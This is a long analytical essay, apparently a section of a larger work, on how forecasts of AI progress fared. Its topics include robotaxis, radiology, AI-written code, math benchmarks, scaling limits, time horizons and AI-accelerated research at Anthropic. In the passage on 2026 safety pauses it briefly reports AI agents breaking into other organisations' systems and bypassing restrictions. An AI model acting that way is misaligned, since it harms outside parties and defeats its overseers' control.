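Brooks argued from the longer figure that AGI is at least 30 to 50 years away. He thought a machine with human-level intelligence ought to be able to drive, so AGI can't arrive before cars that drive themselves anywhere. (In a survey of 18 AI researchers and entrepreneurs, he had named the year 2200 for AGI, and he later wished he had said 2300.) The argument has two weak points. Urmson's 30 to 50 years included the time it takes to spread a working technology across a country, so it is a poor guide to when the technology will first work. Many definitions of AGI also leave out physical work, so a system could meet them without being able to drive.

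Waymo has grown quickly since 2024. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week across 15 markets in 2026. The company's own safety figures, reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), cover 271.3 million driverless miles and show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

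It isn't yet clear that Waymo's business is profitable. Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*) found that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong (2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), though those figures include the division's other ventures.

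### Rare events and liability

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways. Three of its taxis had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists earlier trouble with flooded streets, stopped school buses and a power cut. The company had pulled its cars off freeways in May because of construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June.

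Each of these situations is rare, but a large fleet encounters them constantly. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about every 77 years. Waymo's cars, which cover about 50 million miles a quarter, would encounter it about 50 times a quarter. Engineers can't list all such events in advance, and each is too rare to provide many examples to learn from. A car that handles 99.9% of situations well can perform excellently in a demonstration video but is still far from ready for taxi service.

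Proving that a driverless car is safe also takes a long time. If people die in crashes at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse than people. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published this calculation in 2016. Waymo's total mileage reached roughly that distance only in 2026.

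Liability further slows the deployment of driverless cars. When a person drives into a construction site, the authorities may suspend that person's licence. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so California treated the mistakes of a few as a fault in the whole fleet. Waymo also has no driver to share the blame with. That may be why driver-assistance systems, which leave the owner responsible, reached the market much sooner. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after it launched in Austin.

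### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose students built the network that won the 2012 contest, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years in Hinton's forecast have passed. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and vacancy rates were among the highest ever. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's remark. In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He wrote that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

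That is a fair defence of part of what he said. Software now matches or beats specialists at some narrow tasks. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings by radiologists, though a radiologist still looked at every scan. But his advice about training was a claim about jobs, and software's ability to read images isn't enough to support it.

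One reason is that radiologists do more than interpret images. A study of three hospitals found that they spent only about 36% of their time on interpretation, and the rest on talking to doctors and patients, supervising scans, teaching and other duties. If software took over all the interpretation and nothing else, each radiologist could handle at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6 times, as many cases. If faster and cheaper readings then led doctors to order 1.6 times as many scans, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before.

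Radiology software faces the same obstacles that held back self-driving cars. A typical program checks for one condition, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is wrong, including rare diseases. Programs often do worse at hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in their training data. Someone also has to be held responsible for a missed tumour, and some malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses made by software alone.

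### The share of code written by AI

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve months, by March 2026. People still argue about this forecast.

In October 2025 Amodei claimed that the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked into the claim and concluded that it held for some teams but probably not for the company as a whole. The answer depends on three choices:

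- Whose code counts. Amodei's original words had no restriction to his own company.
- Which code counts. Programmers now ask AI for many short scripts that they run once and throw away. Including these raises the share.
- What counts as writing. A programmer may specify a change in detail, reject two attempts and accept the third.

Taken literally, Amodei's forecast was wrong. Google's finance chief said in February 2026 that AI wrote about half of the company's code, and Google is not a slow adopter. Even Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), claimed only that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its products in May 2026, eight months after the first deadline. But the same report puts that share in the low single digits before February 2025. Someone who dismissed the forecast as absurd and expected 10 or 20% at Anthropic by mid-2026 would have been much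 further off.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of its share of the work, because programmers still had to decide what to build and check the result. AI could therefore write 90% of the lines long before it did 90% of the job.

### Mathematics

Forecasts for mathematics, by contrast, underestimated progress. MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions, released in 2021, when the best model solved 6.9% of them. That summer Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score in each of the next four years. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, nearly the level they had forecast for 2025.

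The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a larger exercise in 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. Some of the questions concerned AI. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced the first accuracy results three years later. The table shows how likely each group had thought the outcomes that actually occurred:

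| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models produced all four events, so the forecasts are more accurately seen as one large error that showed up four times, and the discussions didn't correct it. If the events had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

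The International Mathematical Olympiad is the hardest mathematics contest for school pupils. The median superforecaster expected a machine to win gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had put the chance of gold by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky, who had argued with him about how suddenly AI would advance, had put it at 16% or more.

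Harder tests have stayed difficult for AI for about a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems meant to challenge professional mathematicians. The best model at the time scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem no AI had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected errors in the problems in June 2026 and reduced the set to 43. Questions with wrong answers may have lowered some early scores, but they can't account for most of the rise.

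Scores also rose quickly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Leading models scored in the low single digits when it appeared in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. Test conditions affect scores here too. In the 2025 prize contest, where programs ran offline on a small computing budget, the best entry scored 24%.

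### The institute's expert panel

In November 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, about once a month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts were far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings.

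Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict the longest software task, measured in skilled-human time, that any AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record stood at 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. This already exceeded the public's forecast, and nearly all the progress the other two groups expected by the end of the year had happened with more than seven months left. The institute's report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* noted of an earlier round that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially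 underestimating progress.

The panel forecast AGI much later, with median dates of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as that professional. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, and that most of the panel agrees it has arrived.

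Multiplying the experts' median answers to the two questions gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds date around 2057, not 2050. This is rough, since the two medians may come from different people.

The panel's questions have had problems too. One described three scenarios for 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what share of panelists would pick each in 2030. *A major flaw* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the slow scenario was close to AGI, which left sceptics with no suitable choice. The institute also first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, but someone who is 70% sure of slow progress may still expect nearly all panelists to pick it in 2030. The institute corrected its report, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

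### How AI 2027 scored itself

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it makes many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The scenario had the leading company's valuation rising from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's took six months, until October, so a simple calculation gives a pace of about a third. But its annual revenue reached about $20 billion when the scenario had predicted $18 billion.

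Lifland and Kokotajlo got their result of about 65% for 2025 by averaging within categories and then across them. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They thought it wrong to let one input dominate, and it counts in their favour that they chose the method with the lower score.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, where both of them work, put the pace at 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Part of the increase may come from their decision to drop the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had been very wrong, and some old predictions about computing power. Their largest error was in how much attention the public would pay to AI. They had also expected the Chinese government to bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had. The score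 for how much AI speeds up research was low mostly because they had changed their minds about how large the speed-up was at the start, one of the scenario's writers explained in a comment at Second Thoughts.

It is also unclear whose forecast the grade applies to. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He himself expected a superhuman programmer in 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. Progress at 65 or 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore modestly slower than Kokotajlo forecast, but may be consistent with Lifland's forecast.

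Both of them moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of thousands of volunteers, also moved later. In December 2024 its users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. By February 2026 those dates were 2029 and 2033, according to *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard of AI forecasts. In July 2026 the median was October 2032. Over roughly the same period, forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys moved earlier. The researchers surveyed had more room to do so because they had started at 2059, 28 years later than the Metaculus forecasters.

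### Do well-specified tasks fall early?

One explanation for these errors is that people underestimate AI on tasks with a clear goal and automatic scoring, and overestimate it in the open world. This is plausible because when a computer can check the answers, a model can practise on millions of problems and its mistakes do little harm. Benchmarks also measure average performance, but a self-driving taxi has to handle the hardest situations it meets, even if they are rare.

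Some forecasts made well before the outcome fit this explanation. In 2021 Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and AI-generated propaganda to increase. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that AI beat people at Diplomacy in 2022, but that the propaganda did not appear. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast about software tasks looked too conservative by early March, and that one about papers in top mathematics journals had arguably proved wrong by the summer.

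Other cases contradict this explanation, which predicts that forecasters will underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate revenue, because revenue comes from customers in the open world. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems graded by computer, but the best model reached 81%. The same forecasters underestimated the revenue of AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found that forecasters had overestimated benchmark scores.

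Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the shortfall. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 SWE-bench problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59% of those audited, or 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A sound program that failed all 82 could score no higher than about 84%.

Automatic scoring does not guarantee an early result. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have a program that proved theorems as competently as he did in a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false. Chess had perfect scoring in 1957, but Simon's forecast was still thirty years too early. A clear score helps only once there is a learning method that can use it. Automatic scoring of the final test isn't necessary either, since people graded the proofs at the 2025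 Olympiad.

It seems to matter more who has to check the output and who is harmed by a mistake. A programmer can run AI-written code, see that it fails and ask again, without anyone's permission. That makes the product worth buying even when it is often wrong, which would explain the revenue. A passenger can't retry a freeway journey after a crash, and a patient may not learn for years that a scan was misread. On this account, driverless cars and AI radiology are late partly because of the open world, but also because their errors harm people who can't easily catch them.

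The cases also differ in who made the forecasts. People selling the product made most of the promises that proved too early, while panels with nothing to sell made most of the forecasts that proved too late. Musk was too early about AI in general as well as about cars. In 2024 he thought that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. Hinton was not selling a radiology product, but he had spent decades on neural networks. Separating the effect of the task from that of the forecaster requires the same people to predict both kinds of outcome, as they did in the 2025 survey. They were too optimistic about the benchmark and too pessimistic about the money.

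## Limits on further progress in AI, 2020–2026

Most forecasts that underestimated AI after 2020 underestimated language models, which kept improving as companies trained larger ones on more text. How soon AGI arrives depends partly on how long companies can afford to keep training larger models, and partly on whether these models lack an ability that more training won't give them.

### What each improvement costs

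In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's errors decrease along a smooth curve as its makers increase its size, its training text and the computation they spend on it. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this version:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. *N* is the number of adjustable weights in the network, *D* is the number of tokens it learns from, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not fully predictable.

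Hoffmann's team estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. To halve the avoidable part of the error, a company therefore needs a model about 8 times as large and about 12 times as much text. Computation is proportional to *N* × *D*, so each halving requires about 90 times as much computation. A later reanalysis of the same experiments gives a factor nearer 50.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year. At that pace, a 90-fold increase takes about three years. But the formula covers only the error in predicting text, and nobody has a formula that converts a lower error into the ability to do a particular job.

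### When the inputs would run short

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), researchers at Epoch estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030. These are their central estimates, and the ranges around them span at least a factor of ten:

| Input | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
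| Communication delays within the cluster | 3 × 10³¹ |

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be about 10,000 times as large as Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. If training runs grew fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, companies would reach that size around the end of 2029. Electricity is the tightest limit. Epoch expected single sites of one to five gigawatts by 2030, and by its count xAI's Colossus 2 already had about 0.95 gigawatts in September 2026. Epoch also expected shortages of advanced chip packaging and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

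Money may run short at about the same time. According to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest roughly $760 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Four more years of the same growth would take their annual investment to about $9 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of current annual US economic output. AI could help pay for its own expansion by raising economic output, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out, but the increase would have to be large and rapid.

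The supply of text is finite too. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the public internet held about 300 trillion usable tokens of text, and that developers would use them up between 2026 and 2032. Hoffmann's results imply training on about 20 tokens per weight, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need roughly 800 trillion. However, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found in 2023 that a model learns almost as much from reading the same text up to four times as from reading fresh text. Such repetition would stretch 300 trillion tokens to about 1,200 trillion, so text looks scarce by 2030 but may not run out.

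### Ways around the text shortage

Developers can also train a model on text that other models wrote. If each model learns only from the unfiltered output of the previous one, the models get worse over several generations, because each loses some of the rarer material. Synthetic text works better when there is a way to remove mistakes, such as a program that runs the code or checks the proof.

Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of check. The model attempts many problems, software marks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The method needs problems rather than text, and it produced the "reasoning models" that companies have sold since late 2024. The Korea Times points out that AI is weaker where results are slow or messy, as in the search for cancer cures.

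Reinforcement learning is also an inefficient way to learn from long tasks. In its original training, a model gets a correction on every token it reads, but in reinforcement learning it may write 100,000 tokens and learn only whether its answer was right. Companies could at first expand reinforcement learning enormously because it was a small part of their costs. Once it uses as much computing as the original training, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

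Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. GPT-2 is now easy to match, and progress on larger models may have been faster or slower. The researchers also caution that algorithms have historically improved while computing power was growing. Some ideas can be shown to work only in large experiments, so a shortage of computing power could also slow progress in algorithms.

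### Reliability and time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, which publishes these figures, uses software tasks that take people from a second to many hours. It runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 50% and 80% horizons are two points on the same curve.

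Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes.

Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI agent might be equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, which would give it a half-life, like a radioactive atom. With a half-life of 289 minutes, Opus 4.5's chance of finishing a task of *t* minutes would be 2^(−*t*/289), which equals 80% when *t* is about 93. The measured length for 80% success is less than a third of that, so Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks than expected from its performance on long ones.

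One possible reason is that some tasks are hard for a model however little time they take a person. If a model could never do a fifth of the tasks at any length, it would have no 80% horizon, even with a 50% horizon of a month. Training on the kinds of task the model fails at might fix this. Another possible reason is that a model can notice and repair its mistakes, which helps more on long tasks because they give it more time to do so. Length would then lower its success rate less than the half-life model assumes.

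The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. On the fitted curve, each doubling of task length cuts Opus 4.5's odds of success by about a third. Extending the curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds, compared with about four minutes under the half-life model. Neither estimate means much by itself, because a fitted curve is least trustworthy at its extremes, but the difference between them shows how strongly claims about reliability depend on the shape of the curve. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons remained in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

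Recent time-horizon estimates are uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Its original set had only 14 tasks that take people at least eight hours, and the estimated range for Opus 4.5 extended above 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise. In January 2026, METR increased the number of these long tasks to 31. Even with 31, one more success raises the success rate on them by three percentage points. For a model whose success rate falls as slowly with task length as Opus 4.5's, that could lengthen the 50% horizon by about a quarter. METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

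The trend is also uncertain. METR's earlier doubling time of seven months meant growth of 3.3-fold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update. The update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year, while later estimates of about four months imply eightfold. All of these rates are fast, but after two years the highest would produce a time horizon about 27 times as long as the lowest.

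Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that many people had taken METR's first study as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away. METR's tasks are mainly software problems with clear criteria for success, while much of a new employee's work is less clearly specified. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do most of what a person does in five hours.

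### Learning on the job

AI models normally don't get better at a job with experience as a new employee does, because companies fix their weights before selling them. A model can use whatever is in its current conversation or its notes, but the experience doesn't change the network. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, and one of his reasons was that people can't simply tell a model something and expect it to remember.

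Patel had made the same objection a few months earlier. He imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, each of whom makes one attempt and then leaves written instructions for the next. No instructions would enable a beginner to play well straight away. Retraining the network after every lesson is a poor solution, because new training tends to overwrite what the network already knows, and every customer would need a separate copy.

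Models also need far more examples than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, often says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He argues that people can do this because they have already learned from sight and touch how the physical world behaves, and that text describes too little of it. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

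The best evidence against these objections comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve every game. The best leading model scored about 0.5% at release, which fitted the sceptics' view well. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software.

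Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with different software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. The network's weights were the same in both runs. For these games at least, keeping good notes seems to achieve much of what Karpathy and Patel thought would require a network that keeps learning. However, OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, and a game takes much less time to learn than a profession. The result counts more against Karpathy's argument than against LeCun's, which is mainly about the physical world, where robots still have trouble with unfamiliar drawers.

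### Whether progress is slowing

If any of these limits were already holding AI back, the trend in measured ability should be flattening. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, which examiners also use to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model doesn't have to take every test, and the scale can continue after older tests become too easy.

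The table uses Epoch's scores for four leading models. Its scores differ slightly between editions, so the rates are approximate:

| Model | Released | Score | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Progress on this index shows no sign of slowing. Epoch AI compared how well several kinds of curve predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including this index and METR's 50% horizon. Reasoning models seem to have caused the acceleration. The index has risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

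Scaling laws predict roughly this steady rise, as long as companies keep multiplying the inputs. A limit on power or money would probably not show up in the index until spending had stopped growing, so the index is weak evidence about the 2030s.

Safety pauses delayed some AI training in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models in September. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The companies did this after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems or bypassed restrictions, so the delays don't indicate a technical limit.

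### The research feedback loop

Companies might overcome some of these limits if AI systems took over the research. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion holds only if such systems improve at research faster than the remaining discoveries become harder.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the next ones take:

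| *r* | Months for each successive doubling |
|---|---|
| ½ | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |

When *r* is 2, the infinite series takes about 20 months, so some physical limit must end it. When *r* is ½, full automation still gives a burst of progress, but it fades.

Researchers also have to test their ideas, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

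(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

If labour doubles and computing stays the same, progress speeds up by 46% instead of 100%. Acceleration then needs an *r* of more than about 1.8, because 1.8 × 0.55 is roughly 1. In a harsher version of the formula, where computing and labour can't replace each other at all, extra AI researchers would have to wait for chips. The Korea Times cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. The scientists at Los Alamos accounted for 4% of its cost, and the plants that made uranium and plutonium for 80%.

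Cunningham and colleagues built a more general model. They ask how much a 1% improvement in algorithms changes the rate at which researchers find further improvements, when human labour and computing for training don't grow. There are two effects to add together:

1. The improvement may make the next one easier or harder to find. In most industries it gets harder to keep up the same rate of growth.
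2. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems speed up research. If 1% better algorithms make the systems 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up research by 0.8%, this effect is 0.4%.

The acceleration sustains itself if the total is more than 1%, but if it is less, progress slows unless somebody adds more people or computing. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a self-sustaining acceleration from an intelligence explosion, which they define more strictly as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time. A self-sustaining acceleration can stop, because the size of either effect can change as people, data or computing become scarce.

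Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loop between better AI and more productive AI research wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger. By their rough calculation with Epoch's index, each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Judging by engineers' reports, each point since the arrival of coding agents has added about 9%. At 14 points a year, 9% compounds to a 3.3-fold annual gain in research productivity, and 15% to about sevenfold.

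The futurist Ramez Naam was more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% suggest it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The two calculations appeared in the same month but use different models, so the factors aren't strictly comparable. Still, a disagreement this large leaves plenty of room for error in each.

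Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons: OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and no acceleration was visible yet. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas added that each unit of AI progress has cost more research money than the last. The semiconductor industry has the same problem. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips still improved for decades because the industry kept hiring researchers. An AI company with automated researchers could expand its workforce much faster if it had enough chips.

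Patel, who doubted in 2025 that models could learn on the job, now expects them to transform AI research. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved suddenly because they could practise on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, since models work about 10 times as fast and don't stop at night. (Working 168 hours a week instead of 40, at 10 times the speed, gives a factor of 42.) But experiments don't run 50 times as fast, and a large training run may take weeks to produce a result.

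*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement as a feedback loop that can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. In the model, progress can also be very fast without self-amplification. If the model is right, neither a steady index nor a sudden jump is enough to establish whether the loop is self-amplifying.

### Measurements inside the companies

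People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, so asking researchers is not a reliable way to measure its effect on their work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They thought the tools had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when using them. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the programmers' misjudgment now matters more than the measured slowdown.

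Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of a researcher there, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined the larger claim that one model had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, and suggested that employees who had considered the question carefully would put the figure nearer 1.5. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.5-fold increase in productivity without extra computing power speeds up progress by about 25%.

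Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company rated this using its own models, and people still supervised the work. OpenAI reported in September that people had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour research tasks that its agents completed successfully.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

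Much of the case that METR could publish depends on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models from the second half of 2026. Without the newest models, Anthropic's estimate had been 1.7. This may be one reason Epoch's public index shows no comparable jump. Anthropic's version also relies mostly on private benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

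The result depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices of analysis, and 1.4 when it included every developer's models. METR also cautioned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index may exaggerate the improvement in useful ability because its tasks are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In quick Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said they thought the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Under Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour would produce nearly four times the progress, about double what METR found.

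METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection concerns the computing that Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing. If labour and research computing both doubled, progress would double too, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%. When Tadepalli allows for growth in research computing, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. That makes the feedback loop weaker than METR's 80% suggests, since part of the speed-up would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

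Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but thought it "hard to say exactly how much".

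METR has questioned Anthropic's account before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. This record makes METR's judgement more credible, but it does not replace the missing data.

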